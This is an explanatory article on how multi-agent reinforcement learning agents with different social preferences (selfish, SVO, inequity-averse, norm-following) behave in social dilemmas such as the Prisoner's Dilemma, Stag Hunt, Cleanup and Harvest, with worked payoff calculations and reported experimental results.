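# How reinforcement learning agents with different preferences behave when their outcomes depend on one another

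## What does it mean for learning agents to depend on one another?

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a computer program, called an agent, learns by trial and error which actions bring it reward. The reward is a number the agent receives after an action, such as a point for eating an apple or a penalty for a crash. Multi-agent reinforcement learning places several agents in one environment, where they are mutually dependent because each agent's reward depends on the others' actions as well as its own. This dependence would cause less trouble if all the agents had the same goal, but researchers can reward one agent for its own points, another for the group's total and another for staying ahead of the others. Explaining how such agents treat each other requires some terms from both reinforcement learning and game theory.

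### A single learner

At each step the agent observes the state of its environment, takes an action, receives a reward and arrives in a new state. Its policy is its rule for acting: for every state, a probability for each action. An agent that looked only at the next reward would often do badly, so the usual aim is to maximise the return, a sum of all the rewards to come in which later ones count for less:

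r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

Here r₀ is the first reward, r₁ is the next, and γ is the discount factor, which lies between 0 and 1. The value of a state is the return an agent can expect from that state if it follows a given policy.

Albrecht, Christianos and Schäfer (2024), in *Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, describe a Mars rover choosing between two routes to its base. The short route has a 50% chance of reaching the base, for a reward of 10, and a 50% chance of wrecking the rover, for −10, so its value is 0. The long route passes two sites. The rover receives −1 for reaching each site, or −3 if it gets stuck on the way, which has a 10% chance of happening before the first site and 20% before the second. From the second site it is certain to reach the base and receive 10. With a discount factor γ of 0.95, the long route is worth 4.1 and is the better choice. If only γ changes, to 0.4, the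 rover gives less weight to later rewards. The same calculation then gives the long route a value of about −0.55, which makes the short route better.

The agent does not know these odds when it starts. It keeps an estimate of the value of each action in each state and corrects the estimate after every step:

new estimate = old estimate + α × (target − old estimate)

The learning rate α sets the size of the correction. In Q-learning, a common method, the target is the reward just received plus γ times the best estimated value in the next state. The agent must also try actions that do not look best, or it would never discover that an estimate was too low. Other methods adjust the policy directly, usually by changing the weights of a neural network. Actor-critic agents, which are common in this field, learn both value estimates and a policy.

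### Several learners and a moving target

The standard model for several agents is the Markov game, or stochastic game, which Lloyd Shapley introduced in 1953. It has a set of states, a set of actions for each agent, a transition rule and a separate reward function for each agent. The agents act at once, and the next state and everyone's rewards depend on all of their actions. McKee, Gemp and colleagues (2020), in *Social Diversity and Social Preferences in Mixed-Motive Reinforcement Learning*, note that agents in such a game affect each other both directly and by changing the state. For example, an agent can harm its neighbour directly by fining it, or through the state by eating the last apple on a tree, a loss the neighbour may not feel until much later.

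For the rover there was a best policy. In a Markov game, as *Solipsistic Superintelligence is Unlikely to be Cooperative* (2026) puts it, no single optimal policy exists, because each agent's best response depends on the policies of the others. An independent learner ignores this. It treats the other agents as part of the environment and applies a single-agent method to its own experience. The survey *Reinforcement Learning* (2024) sets out the difficulty. Suppose each agent chooses its action from the current state. Then, from agent i's side, the chance of reaching state s′ from state s after action aᵢ is an average over everything the others might do:

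Tᵢ(s′ | s, aᵢ) = Σ T(s′ | s, aᵢ, a₋ᵢ) × (probability that the others play a₋ᵢ in s)

where a₋ᵢ stands for the others' actions and the sum runs over all of them. The rule T is fixed. The probabilities are not, because the others are learning too, and so Tᵢ shifts under agent i while it is trying to estimate values from it. Rock-paper-scissors makes the point in miniature for Maisonhaute, Soulié and Michel (2026), in *A Modular Perspective for Modeling MARL Systems*. If A always plays rock, B should always play paper. Once A adapts, paper is the wrong answer to a situation that looks to B exactly as it did before.

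Researchers still use independent learners because they need no messages or central coordinator, and so scale well. But these agents may not converge. *Independent Reinforcement Learning in Discounted Markov Games* (2026) treats convergence with a reasonable amount of data and computation as the hard part, which is a much stronger requirement than convergence in principle.

### Mixed motives

Players of the card game Hanabi depend on one another without conflict, because they win or lose together. In Go, the conflict is total. The economist Thomas Schelling called the games in between mixed-motive, and McKee and colleagues quote his description of each player's relation to the other as "the mixture of mutual dependence and conflict, of partnership and competition".

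Three small games cover many of the ways agents can depend on one another. In each, two players simultaneously choose to cooperate (C) or defect (D). The table gives the row player's payoffs from *Heterogeneous Social Value Orientation Leads to Meaningful Diversity in Sequential Social Dilemmas* (Madhushani, Leibo and colleagues, 2023). The first letter is the row player's move, so DC means the row player defects and the other player cooperates. The games are symmetric, so the same payoffs apply to the other player.

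| Game | CC | CD | DC | DD | Greed (DC above CC) | Fear (DD above CD) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's Dilemma | 3 | 0 | 5 | 1 | yes | yes |
| Chicken | 3 | 2 | 5 | 0 | yes | no |
| Stag Hunt | 4 | 0 | 2 | 2 | no | yes |

Greed and fear here are comparisons between payoffs and do not require the agent to have emotions. Greed is present when an agent gets a higher payoff from exploiting a cooperator, which means defecting while the other cooperates, than from cooperating with it. Fear is present when an agent that expects the other to defect gets a higher payoff by defecting too. A mixed-motive game is a social dilemma if mutual cooperation gives every player a higher payoff than mutual defection, but at least one of greed and fear gives players a reason to defect.

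A Nash equilibrium is a combination of strategies from which no player can gain by changing its own strategy alone. The Prisoner's Dilemma has one, mutual defection, because defecting earns more than cooperating whatever the other player does (5 instead of 3 against a cooperator, and 1 instead of 0 against a defector). Chicken has two in which the players do not randomise. In each, one player defects and the other gives way, since giving way to a defector earns 2 and a collision earns 0. Each player prefers to be the one who defects. With these payoffs, the unequal outcome also yields a larger total than mutual cooperation (7 against 6), so cooperation is not clearly best for the group. In the Stag Hunt, mutual cooperation and mutual defection are both equilibria. Both players prefer mutual cooperation, but a player who hunts the stag alone gets nothing.

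A partner's changing policy affects the best reply in some games but not in others. In a single round of the Prisoner's Dilemma, D is the best reply whatever the partner does. In the Stag Hunt, a player whose partner cooperates with probability p earns 4p on average from C and 2 from D, so C is the better reply only when p is above one half. Two independent learners who both start out choosing C less than half the time can therefore push each other further toward D.

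Madhushani and colleagues also have agents play these games by moving around a grid, a setup that later experiments share. Each player starts with one green token for cooperation and one red token for defection, collects more, and then fires a beam at the other player to trigger the payoff. The share of green tokens a player holds is its probability of cooperating, so a player with three green and one red cooperates with probability 0.75. An agent therefore has to learn to find the right tokens before the encounter, rather than simply choose an action.

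### How much dependence?

In the 1970s, the social psychologists Harold Kelley and John Thibaut developed a way to split a payoff matrix according to who controls what. Their interdependence theory is about people, but the procedure needs only the four payoffs, so it also works for learning agents. Here is how it applies to the Prisoner's Dilemma above.

The row player's own control is the change in its average payoff when it switches from D to C. It averages (5 + 1)/2 = 3 when it defects and (3 + 0)/2 = 1.5 when it cooperates, a change of −1.5. The partner's control is the change in the row player's average payoff when the partner makes the same switch. The row player averages (0 + 1)/2 = 0.5 when the partner defects and (3 + 5)/2 = 4 when the partner cooperates, a change of +3.5. The joint term is the row player's average payoff when the two moves match, (3 + 1)/2 = 2, minus its average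 when they differ, (0 + 5)/2 = 2.5, which gives −0.5.

These numbers and the average of all four cells are enough to recover every payoff exactly. For example, adding half of each term to the average, 2.25, gives the payoff for mutual cooperation: 2.25 − 0.75 + 1.75 − 0.25 = 3. *An Atlas of Interpersonal Situations* (2003) shows at length that every two-by-two pattern can be built this way.

A large partner term means high dependence because it measures how far the other player can move one's results while one's own behaviour stays the same. Here the row player can shift its own average by 1.5 and its partner can shift it by 3.5. Wagner and Arkin (2008), in *Analyzing social situations for human–robot interaction*, use Kelley and Thibaut's formula to turn the terms into a single figure between 0 and 1:

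dependence = (partner² + joint²) / (own² + partner² + joint²)

Their example is a robot and a human at the site of a toxic spill. In one version, the robot earns 5 for cleaning up and 1 for rescuing victims whatever the human does, so the partner and joint terms are zero and its dependence is 0. In the other version, victims need cleaning before anyone can move them. The robot earns nothing unless the two coordinate, so its results depend largely on the human's choice.

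A second formula from the same source measures correspondence, or how far the two players' payoffs rise and fall together, from −1 for pure conflict to +1 for identical interests. Applied to the three games, the two formulas give:

| Game | Own | Partner | Joint | Dependence | Correspondence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's Dilemma | −1.5 | +3.5 | −0.5 | 0.85 | −0.69 |
| Chicken | 0 | +3 | −2 | 1 | 0.31 |
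| Stag Hunt | 0 | +2 | +2 | 1 | 0.50 |

The Stag Hunt is the most harmonious of the three games but shows more dependence than the Prisoner's Dilemma, so Schelling's two ingredients can vary separately. However, the figure of 1 comes from averages that treat the partner's two moves as equally likely. Against such a partner, a player of Chicken or Stag Hunt earns the same from C as from D. Against a partner who reliably cooperates, the row player's choice in the Stag Hunt changes its payoff by 2 points.

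Wildschut and Insko (2025), in *Power effects on interindividual and intergroup competition*, use the same split with older names, calling the own term reflexive control, the partner term fate control and the joint term behaviour control. Their Prisoner's Dilemma, with terms of size 20, 40 and 0, has a dependence of 0.8. Dependence can also be unequal, with one player's choices affecting the other's results more than the reverse. All these figures describe the payoffs set by the game. An agent that cares about others' rewards learns from altered payoffs, which Kelley and Thibaut called the effective matrix.

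### Cleanup and Harvest

Most shared-resource problems are too complex for a two-by-two payoff matrix. In *Inequity aversion improves cooperation in intertemporal social dilemmas*, Hughes, Leibo and colleagues (2018) built two five-player grid games that many later experiments reuse. In both, an agent gains 1 point for each apple it eats and sees only a window of 15 by 15 cells. Each agent can also fire a fining beam, which takes 1 point from the agent that fires it and 50 from the agent it hits.

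In Cleanup, apples grow in a field watered by a river some distance away, and their growth slows as waste builds up in the river. Once waste covers 40% of the river, no apples grow, and every episode starts beyond that point. At least one agent therefore has to leave the field to clean the river, and cleaning earns no reward. Each agent does best by staying in the field while others clean, but if they all stay, there are no apples to eat. Economists call this a public goods problem.

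Harvest is a commons problem, where agents cooperate by holding back from eating apples. An apple regrows with a probability that depends on how many other apples remain within two cells: 5% per step with three or more, 2% with two, 0.5% with one, and 0% with none. A stripped area stays bare until the episode ends after 1,000 steps. McKee and colleagues use a variant, HarvestPatch, which divides the orchard into separate patches, so it is easy to spot when an agent destroys a patch by eating its last apple.

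Hughes and colleagues use Schelling diagrams to show that these are social dilemmas. A Schelling diagram has two lines, which plot what one player earns by cooperating and by defecting against the number of other players who cooperate. In the simplest case, the Prisoner's Dilemma with one other player, the cooperator's line rises from 0 to 3 and the defector's from 1 to 5. The defector's line is higher throughout, so each player has reason to defect, yet each earns more when everyone cooperates (3) than when nobody does (1). A gap in favour of defection on the right of the diagram, where the others cooperate, represents greed, and one on the left, where they defect, represents fear. The slope of each line shows how much the player depends on the others, since it is what the player gains when one more of them cooperates. In the Stag Hunt the defector's line is flat at 2, so a player can avoid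 this dependence by defecting.

Nobody can work out such lines from the rules of a grid game alone, because an agent there has thousands of possible policies and none is labeled "cooperate". Hughes and colleagues therefore trained agents under restrictions. In Harvest, they produced cooperators by blocking some agents from picking apples where few were left. In Cleanup, they produced free-riders by removing some agents' ability to clean, and gave the rest a small share of the group's reward to encourage them to clean. They then measured the average earnings of each type in groups with different mixes of the two, and in both games the lines met the conditions for a dilemma. This result covers only the policies they trained, so a cleverer policy, perhaps one that makes good use of fines, might still escape the dilemma.

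In both games, unlike the matrix games, defection brings an immediate reward and does its damage later, which is why Hughes and colleagues call them intertemporal social dilemmas. An agent has to connect a bare orchard with apples it ate long before.

### When is a difference a difference in preference?

That delay makes it risky to infer motives from behavior. An agent that strips the orchard may be selfish, but it may also have a low discount factor or have learned too little to link picking the apples with the bare ground that follows. Maisonhaute and colleagues recommend describing any multi-agent system in separate modules, including the reward model, the learning algorithm, the information available to each agent and any model it keeps of the others. A preference, as the term is used here, belongs to the reward model. It transforms the game reward from the environment (which papers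 often call extrinsic reward) into the number from which the agent learns. Skill, information and the learning rule are not part of the reward model, so a clean experiment on preferences holds them fixed.

Agents with identical preferences can behave differently. When Hughes and colleagues gave all five agents in Cleanup the same dislike of being ahead, two of them began cleaning regularly. An observer who saw only the behaviour might have concluded that those two had a stronger sense of duty. Madhushani and colleagues guard against this mistake by training a set of purely selfish agents for comparison, which indicates roughly how much behaviour varies among agents with the same motive.

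Information is harder to hold fixed because some preferences require information that others don't. An agent cannot dislike inequality without some measure of what others earn, and Hughes and colleagues let their agents observe a running record of every player's rewards. Selfish agents don't need this record, but if they lack it, they differ from the other agents in both information and preferences, and either difference could explain an improvement in cooperation.

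## How does a preference change the game an agent is playing?

Kelley and Thibaut, whose split of the payoff matrix gave the measures of dependence above, also described how a preference changes a game. The rules of a game set the given matrix, which lists what each player earns in each outcome. A player then revalues each outcome based on its preferences about its own and the other player's earnings. They called this revaluation an outcome transformation. The player acts on the resulting matrix, which they called the effective matrix. For a learning agent, the given matrix contains game rewards and the effective matrix contains effective rewards.

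McKee and colleagues illustrate the idea with two extreme preferences, which we can apply to a Prisoner's Dilemma that pays an agent 3 for mutual cooperation, 0 for cooperating with a defector, 5 for defecting on a cooperator and 1 for mutual defection. An altruist that cares only about its partner replaces its own payoff with the partner's. Its rewards for those four outcomes become 3, 5, 0 and 1, so it does better by cooperating whatever the partner does. A competitor that wants the largest possible lead subtracts the partner's payoff from its own. Its rewards become 0, −5, 5 and 0, so it does better by defecting whatever the partner does.

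The transformation changes the effective reward an agent learns from, but not the game reward it earns. An altruist that cooperates with a defector has an effective reward of 5 and a game reward of 0. We can therefore use effective rewards to predict what agents will do, and game rewards to measure who gained from it.

### Weighing the partner's reward

Social value orientation (SVO) covers the range between these extremes with a single angle, θ. Madhushani and colleagues define it as a weighted sum:

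effective reward = cos θ × own reward + sin θ × mean reward of the others

At 0° the agent counts only its own reward, at 90° only the others', and at 45° it gives the two equal weight. At −45° it is the competitor, apart from a change of scale. In the Prisoner's Dilemma the four effective rewards are:

- CC: 3 cos θ + 3 sin θ
- CD: 5 sin θ
- DC: 5 cos θ
- DD: cos θ + sin θ

If the partner defects, cooperating is better when 5 sin θ > cos θ + sin θ, which means tan θ > 1/4, or θ above about 14°. If the partner cooperates, cooperating is better when 3 cos θ + 3 sin θ > 5 cos θ, which means tan θ > 2/3, or θ above about 33.7°.

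Defection dominates below 14°, meaning that it is the better choice whichever move the partner makes, and cooperation dominates above 33.7°. Between the two thresholds, the agent cooperates with a defector and defects on a cooperator, because mild concern for the partner is enough to justify cooperation only in the first case. By switching to cooperation, the agent loses 1 point and its partner gains 4 if the partner defects, whereas the agent loses 2 points and its partner gains 3 if the partner cooperates.

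For example, an agent at 20° has effective rewards of 3.85 for mutual cooperation, 1.71 for cooperating with a defector, 4.70 for defecting on a cooperator and 1.28 for mutual defection. A selfish partner defects whatever the agent does, and the agent's best reply is to cooperate, since 1.71 is more than 1.28. This is the pair's only equilibrium. In the original rewards, the selfish agent exploits the other and earns 5, while the other earns 0. Two selfish agents would have earned 1 each. The 20° agent's concern for its partner therefore raises the pair's total from 2 to 5, but the selfish partner gains 4 and the caring agent loses 1.

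When two 20° agents play each other, their effective rewards have the same ranking as in Chicken. The game therefore has two equilibria in which neither agent randomises, and in each of them one agent defects while the other cooperates. Mutual cooperation becomes an equilibrium only when both angles reach 33.7°. But a higher angle does not protect an agent against a selfish partner, since agents at 45° and 90° also cooperate with a defector.

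Madhushani and colleagues trained agents on this same matrix, and their results are consistent with the calculation but test only part of it. The agents' angles were −15°, 0°, 60° and 75°, all outside the middle range, and the agents learned to cooperate or defect regardless of what their partner did. An angle between 14° and 33.7° would have been a stronger test, because in that range the formula predicts that an agent's choice will depend on its partner's.

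### One name, several formulas

McKee and colleagues build SVO differently. Their agent has a target for how rewards should be divided, and it pays a penalty for missing the target:

effective reward = own reward − w × |target angle − observed angle|

The observed angle is the arctangent of the ratio of the others' mean reward to the agent's own. The strength of the preference is set by w. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, the angle is 45° when both players make the same move, because they earn the same reward. It is 90° for an agent that cooperates with a defector and 0° for one that defects on a cooperator.

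An agent with a target of 45° therefore receives no penalty for mutual cooperation or mutual defection, but is penalized for both unequal outcomes. With angles in radians, the penalty for a 45° miss is 0.785w. Defecting on a cooperator yields 5 − 0.785w, which is less than the 3 for mutual cooperation once w exceeds about 2.55. Cooperating with a defector yields −0.785w, always less than the 1 for mutual defection. With a strong enough preference, this agent therefore cooperates with cooperators and defects on defectors. A 45° agent built with the cosine formula cooperates with both.

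In a third version, *Self-Referenced Social Preferences* (Mohamed, Kotamreddy and Jose, 2026) adds the cosine expression to the agent's own reward instead of replacing the reward with it, so the agent's own reward counts twice. In a single round, with the added term at full strength and an angle of 45°, the weights are 1.71 on the agent's own reward and 0.71 on the partner's, the same ratio as in the plain cosine formula at 22.5°. This ratio is in the middle range, so the agent gives way to defectors and takes advantage of cooperators.

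Depending on the formula, the label "45°" can describe an agent that always cooperates, one that matches its partner's move or one that does the opposite of its partner. Results for SVO agents are comparable only if they use the same formula. *SocialJax* (2025), a suite of environments and standard methods for this kind of research, still uses the penalty version, which defines SVO through the reward angle.

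Scaling the payoffs also affects the formulas differently. If every payoff were ten times larger, neither the cosine thresholds nor the observed angles in the penalty formula would change. The penalty would therefore stay the same size while the temptation to defect grew tenfold, so w would have to grow with it.

The weight an agent gives each other player also depends on group size, because both formulas use the mean of the others' rewards. An angle of 45° in the cosine formula therefore weights all players equally only when there are two. In a group of five, an agent at 45° gives each of the other four a quarter of the weight it gives itself. To maximise the group's total reward, it would need an angle whose tangent is 4, about 76°.

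### Disliking inequality

The economists Ernst Fehr and Klaus Schmidt proposed a preference that depends on differences between rewards. As Hughes and colleagues present it, agent i in a group of N has the effective reward

rᵢ − envy/(N − 1) × Σ max(rⱼ − rᵢ, 0) − guilt/(N − 1) × Σ max(rᵢ − rⱼ, 0)

where each sum runs over the other agents j. The first sum adds up how far others are ahead, and the second how far they are behind. Envy and guilt are here the names of two weights. Fehr and Schmidt argued that envy is the larger of the two in most people, though Hughes and colleagues describe the evidence as mixed.

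In the Prisoner's Dilemma, mutual cooperation is still worth 3 and mutual defection 1, because both agents receive the same payoff. Cooperating with a defector is worth 0 − 5 × envy, and defecting on a cooperator is worth 5 − 5 × guilt. Cooperation is therefore the better reply to a cooperator when guilt is above 0.4, which brings the value of defecting below 3. Defection remains the better reply to a defector whatever the weights, because it is worth 1 and cooperating is worth at most 0.

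If both agents have guilt above 0.4, mutual cooperation becomes an equilibrium, but mutual defection remains one. The preference turns the Prisoner's Dilemma into a Stag Hunt. A selfish partner still defects, so the inequity-averse agent defects too, and each earns 1.

The table compares the preferences. The last column gives the game rewards in the equilibrium with a selfish partner, with the agent's own reward first.

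| Preference | CC | CD | DC | DD | Reply to C | Reply to D | With a selfish partner |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Selfish | 3 | 0 | 5 | 1 | D | D | 1 and 1 |
| SVO 20° (cosine) | 3.85 | 1.71 | 4.70 | 1.28 | D | C | 0 and 5 |
| SVO 45° (cosine) | 4.24 | 3.54 | 3.54 | 1.41 | C | C | 0 and 5 |
| Guilt 0.6, no envy | 3 | 0 | 2 | 1 | C | D | 1 and 1 |

Researchers would call both the 45° agent and the guilty agent prosocial, and each can sustain cooperation with a partner of its own kind. Against a selfish partner, the 45° agent keeps giving because it values its partner's reward, while the guilty agent protects itself because it dislikes inequality. Kelley and Thibaut had noticed the 45° agent's weakness in people. McKee and colleagues quote their observation that in a number of games, once one player has adopted a prosocial transformation, the other does better by sticking to its own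 given payoffs.

Inequity aversion helps an agent protect itself, but two inequity-averse agents can get stuck in mutual defection. With guilt at 0.6 and no envy, an agent does better by cooperating only if it expects its partner to cooperate more than half the time. Adding envy of 1 raises this threshold to six times in seven, because envy further lowers the agent's utility when it is exploited. Two 45° agents avoid this problem because each does better by cooperating, whatever it expects its partner to do.

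The two kinds of preference are also the ends of a scale. Wei, Ogura and colleagues (2022), in *Integrated Altruistic and Fairness Preference Induces Advanced Mutual Cooperation in Sequential Social Dilemmas*, combine them in one formula, given here for two players:

effective reward = (a × ownᵖ + (1 − a) × otherᵖ)^(1/p)

The weight a measures selfishness, and p, which can be at most 1, controls the concern for equality. At p = 1 the formula is a plain weighted sum, like the cosine version of SVO. As p falls, an unequal pair of rewards is worth less, until only the smaller of the two counts. In the Prisoner's Dilemma with a = 0.5 and p = 1, cooperating with a defector is worth 2.5 and mutual defection is worth 1, so the agent can be exploited. When p is below about 0.43, cooperating with a defector is worth less than 1, so the agent defects against defectors but still cooperates with cooperators.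 An agent that cares about its partner's reward can therefore avoid exploitation if it also cares enough about equality.

### Inequality over time

Fehr and Schmidt's formula compares payoffs from a single round. In a grid game two agents may eat equally many apples but at different moments, and a step-by-step comparison would find inequality at every bite. Hughes and colleagues therefore compare running totals in which old rewards fade:

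eⱼ(t) = γλ × eⱼ(t − 1) + rⱼ(t)

Here eⱼ(t) is agent j's smoothed reward at step t, γ is the discount factor, and λ sets how quickly past rewards lose weight. The agent still receives its own reward for the current step, but the envy and guilt terms now compare the smoothed rewards.

This changes what the weights mean. A lead gained in one step stays in the running total and is penalized again at every later step as it fades. If no other rewards arrive, the discounted sum of those penalties is the original penalty divided by 1 − γ²λ. For example, if γ is 0.99 and λ is 0.95, the total is about 14.5 times the single-step penalty, and the guilt weight needed to deter defection in the example falls from 0.4 to about 0.03. Hughes and colleagues got their strongest results with an envy weight of 5 and a guilt weight of only 0.05. That guilt weight would be too small to deter defection in the one-shot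 matrix, so thresholds from one setting do not apply directly to the other.

Smoothed rewards also include only past rewards. Mohamed and colleagues point out that an agent that has just cleaned the river seems worse off than the others, even though apples will soon grow for it. They add an estimate of the future rewards each agent can expect from its current position. For a similar reason, Wei and colleagues apply their formula to returns, which include future rewards.

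Mohamed and colleagues also drop the usual assumption that agents can observe each other's rewards. Each agent learns to predict its own reward from what it observes and does, then applies the same predictor to what it sees happen to others. This recovers the others' rewards if everyone is rewarded for the same things. Otherwise, the agent estimates what it would have received in the other's place, so the given matrix it transforms contains these estimates instead of the others' actual rewards.

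### Obeying a norm

Some preferences don't depend on earnings. *Modeling Moral Choices in Social Dilemmas with Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Tennant, Hailes and Musolesi, 2023) includes agents that learn from a bonus for cooperating, or from a penalty for defecting on a partner who cooperated in the previous round. Neither reward includes the game's payoffs, so raising the temptation to defect from 5 to 500 would not change what these agents learn from, and there is no payoff threshold to calculate.

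With the bonus, cooperation dominates, and a selfish partner can exploit the agent just as it exploits a 45° agent. The penalty is harder to analyse because it depends on the partner's last move, which a single two-by-two matrix can't represent. After a round in which the partner defected, the agent receives zero for either move. It therefore has no immediate reason to prefer one, and its choice may depend on how it learns and which move it happened to try first.

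### How much concern is enough?

The 33.7° threshold belongs to one set of payoffs. Game theorists have a general measure of how much concern for others a game requires, which Apt and Schäfer (2011), in *Selfishness Level of Strategic Games*, call the selfishness level. They add a share of total welfare, the sum of all players' payoffs, to each player's own payoff:

effective reward = own payoff + weight × total welfare

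The selfishness level is the smallest weight on total welfare at which an outcome with the highest total welfare becomes a Nash equilibrium in which no player randomises. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, that outcome is mutual cooperation, with a total of 6. A player who defects from it gains 2 points but lowers the total by 1, to 5. The loss multiplied by the weight must at least equal the gain, so the selfishness level is 2/1 = 2.

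This is the SVO threshold expressed as a weight instead of an angle. Total welfare includes the player's own payoff, so adding twice the total to that payoff gives a weight of 3 on the player's own payoff and 2 on the partner's. The ratio is 2/3, which is the tangent of 33.7°. Apt and Schäfer prove that several other ways of writing altruism into payoffs are also equivalent once the weights are converted.

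*The Selfishness Level of Social Dilemmas* (Roesch, Leonardos and Du, 2024) shows that the measure accounts for greed, the gain from defecting on a cooperator, but not for fear, the loss from cooperating with a defector. This omission doesn't matter in the example, because fear disappears at 14°, well before greed does. But if mutual defection paid 2.5 instead of 1, the selfishness level would still be 2, yet cooperating with a defector would be worthwhile only above 45°. Two agents at 40° would then be in a Stag Hunt, where they could both cooperate or both defect. An ordinary Stag Hunt has a selfishness level of 0 because its best outcome is already an equilibrium, but players can still fail to reach it.

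*Resolving social dilemmas with minimal reward transfer* (Willis, Du and colleagues, 2023) defines a stricter measure, the self-interest level. This is the largest share of its own reward that each player can keep, with the rest split equally among the others, while cooperation is still the better choice whatever the others do. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, a player who keeps a share s gets 5s from defecting on a cooperator and 3 from cooperating, so s can be at most 0.6. The other 0.4 goes to the partner, and the ratio of the share given to the share kept is again 2/3. For a Stag Hunt with payoffs of 4, 0, 3 and 1, the self-interest level is 2/3, so players have to give away a third of their rewards even though the selfishness level is 0.

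Sharing rewards and changing preferences are different remedies, even when the calculations match. Under a sharing contract with s = 0.6, a player who cooperates with a defector receives 2 of the defector's 5 points. An agent with the matching SVO angle values those points, but the defector keeps them.

A larger group can raise or lower the requirement, depending on whether the benefit of cooperation is divided among the players or given in full to each of the others. In a public goods game, where a fund multiplies the players' contributions by m and divides the result equally among n players, Apt and Schäfer find a selfishness level of (1 − m/n)/(m − 1). With m = 2, it rises from 0.5 for four players to 0.9 for twenty, because each contributor gets back a smaller part of what it puts in. In their many-player Prisoner's Dilemma, each cooperator gives the full benefit to every other player,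 and the selfishness level falls as the group grows.

### Equilibria and learners

These thresholds determine which outcomes are stable once agents reach them, but not whether learning agents will reach them. Two agents with guilt of 0.6 have two equilibria, and which one they learn depends on how often each happens to cooperate early in training. Even when there is only one equilibrium, agents still have to find the behaviour it requires, which in a grid game may take thousands of well-chosen steps.

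Willis, Du and colleagues (2025), in *Quantifying the Self-Interest Level of Markov Social Dilemmas*, estimated the threshold for such games by training agents. They first trained independent learners to be selfish, then made them share more and more of their rewards and looked for the point where total reward peaked. In seven-player versions of the games, agents could keep about 29% of their own rewards in Harvest and 25% in Cleanup. On the cosine scale, these shares are angles of roughly 67° and 72°, far above the 33.7° of the two-player example.

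Agents that had trained alone, and so had not yet settled into selfish play with others, learned to cooperate while keeping somewhat more than those shares, though they learned more slowly. The estimates therefore describe how much sharing it takes to get agents to stop playing selfishly once they have learned to, and agents that never learned to may need to share less.

Even perfectly shared interests did not guarantee a good result. When the seven Harvest agents shared rewards so fully that each was in effect working for the group's total, together they still collected less than one agent could alone. All seven would have earned more if six had done nothing and left the apples to the seventh.

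In a third game, Externality Mushrooms, agents can miss an outcome that would increase each one's own reward. Red mushrooms reward only the agent that eats them, while green ones give a reward that everyone shares. Eating a mushroom makes more of the same colour grow, so an agent that eats green gains later, when the others eat the new green mushrooms. Agents trained together from the start ate almost only red. Agents learned the value of green only when Willis and colleagues began training with one agent and gradually added the others.

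## What happens when two learners with different motives meet?

Equilibrium thresholds do not show what two agents will do when they learn at the same time, each changing the conditions under which the other learns. Tennant and colleagues studied this with six types of agent. One type was selfish, and the other five had rewards that were simplified versions of ideas from moral philosophy. The researchers paired each type with itself and every other type in three repeated games.

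### Six motives and three games

The games are a Prisoner's Dilemma, a Stag Hunt and a Volunteer's Dilemma, which is another name for Chicken. Their payoffs differ a little from those used so far. The table shows the row player's payoffs, with the row player's move listed first.

| Game | CC | CD | DC | DD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's Dilemma | 3 | 1 | 4 | 2 |
| Volunteer's Dilemma | 4 | 2 | 5 | 1 |
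| Stag Hunt | 5 | 1 | 4 | 2 |

Each type of agent learns from a different effective reward. The next table shows those rewards in the Prisoner's Dilemma.

| Agent | Effective reward | CC | CD | DC | DD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Selfish | its own payoff | 3 | 1 | 4 | 2 |
| Utilitarian | the sum of both payoffs | 6 | 5 | 5 | 4 |
| Deontological | −5 for defecting if the partner cooperated in the previous round, otherwise 0 | 0 | 0 | −5 or 0 | −5 or 0 |
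| Equality | 1 minus the gap between the payoffs divided by their sum | 1 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 1 |
| Kindness | 5 for cooperating, otherwise 0 | 5 | 5 | 0 | 0 |
| Mixed | half equality, half kindness (rescaled to a maximum of 1) | 1 | 0.7 | 0.2 | 0.5 |

The utilitarian agent is the same as the 45° agent of the cosine formula, except for its scale. The deontological agent is named after the branch of ethics that judges actions by rules, and its rule is to return cooperation. Tennant and colleagues call the last three agents virtue agents because each follows its own standard.

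All the agents use the simplest form of Q-learning, which stores value estimates in a table instead of a neural network. Each agent sees only the pair of moves from the previous round. There are four such pairs and two possible moves, so the table has eight entries. All entries start at zero, the learning rate is 0.01 and the discount factor is 0.9. The agents make only random moves at first, and the share of random moves falls steadily to zero over the 10,000 rounds of a run. Tennant and colleagues ran each pairing 100 times and recorded what the two agents were doing at the end, so the percentages below are shares of runs.

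### Who exploits whom in the Prisoner's Dilemma

The selfish agent learned to defect against every partner. It exploited the utilitarian, deontological, kindness and mixed agents in 100% of runs, earning 4 points a round while its partner earned 1. With an equality agent or another selfish agent, it ended in mutual defection every time, and each agent earned 2 points. When the four types it exploited were paired with each other, they cooperated in every run and earned 3 points each.

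The effective rewards in the table are enough to explain the result for three of those four types. Cooperation dominates for the utilitarian, kindness and mixed agents, so they have no reason to stop cooperating when a partner defects.

The deontological agent, by contrast, has no immediate reason to prefer either move after its partner defects. Under the published learning rule, its estimates for both moves in that situation stay at their starting value of zero, so its choice depends on how the program breaks ties. The agent kept cooperating with defectors in every run, so the program must have broken ties in favor of cooperation.

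If the agent had defected whenever its partner had just defected, it would have been copying its partner's last move, a strategy known as tit-for-tat. A selfish agent with a discount factor of 0.9 does best by cooperating with such a partner. Steady cooperation has a return of 30, compared with about 26 for alternating between cooperation and defection and 22 for steady defection. The agent's rule therefore does not make exploitation inevitable, and with a small change to the program, its selfish partner might have learned to cooperate. Tennant and colleagues leave open how agents would behave if their norm were to punish defection with defection.

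### Less greed or less fear

In the other two games, the selfish agent has only one of the two reasons to defect. Greed remains in the Volunteer's Dilemma, and fear in the Stag Hunt. The results for selfish agents are much more mixed:

| Selfish agent's partner | Prisoner's Dilemma | Volunteer's Dilemma | Stag Hunt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Selfish | both defect in 100% | both cooperate in 21% | both defect in 36% |
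| Equality | both defect in 100% | both cooperate in 34% | both cooperate in 45%, both defect in 42% |
| Utilitarian, deontological, kindness or mixed | selfish agent exploits partner in 100% | both cooperate in over 40%, selfish agent exploits partner in 56–57% | both cooperate in over 55%, selfish agent exploits partner in up to 43% |

In the Volunteer's Dilemma, two selfish agents both cooperated in only 21% of runs and both defected in at most a quarter. In the remaining runs, more than half of the total, one agent exploited the other, as we would expect from the equilibria of Chicken.

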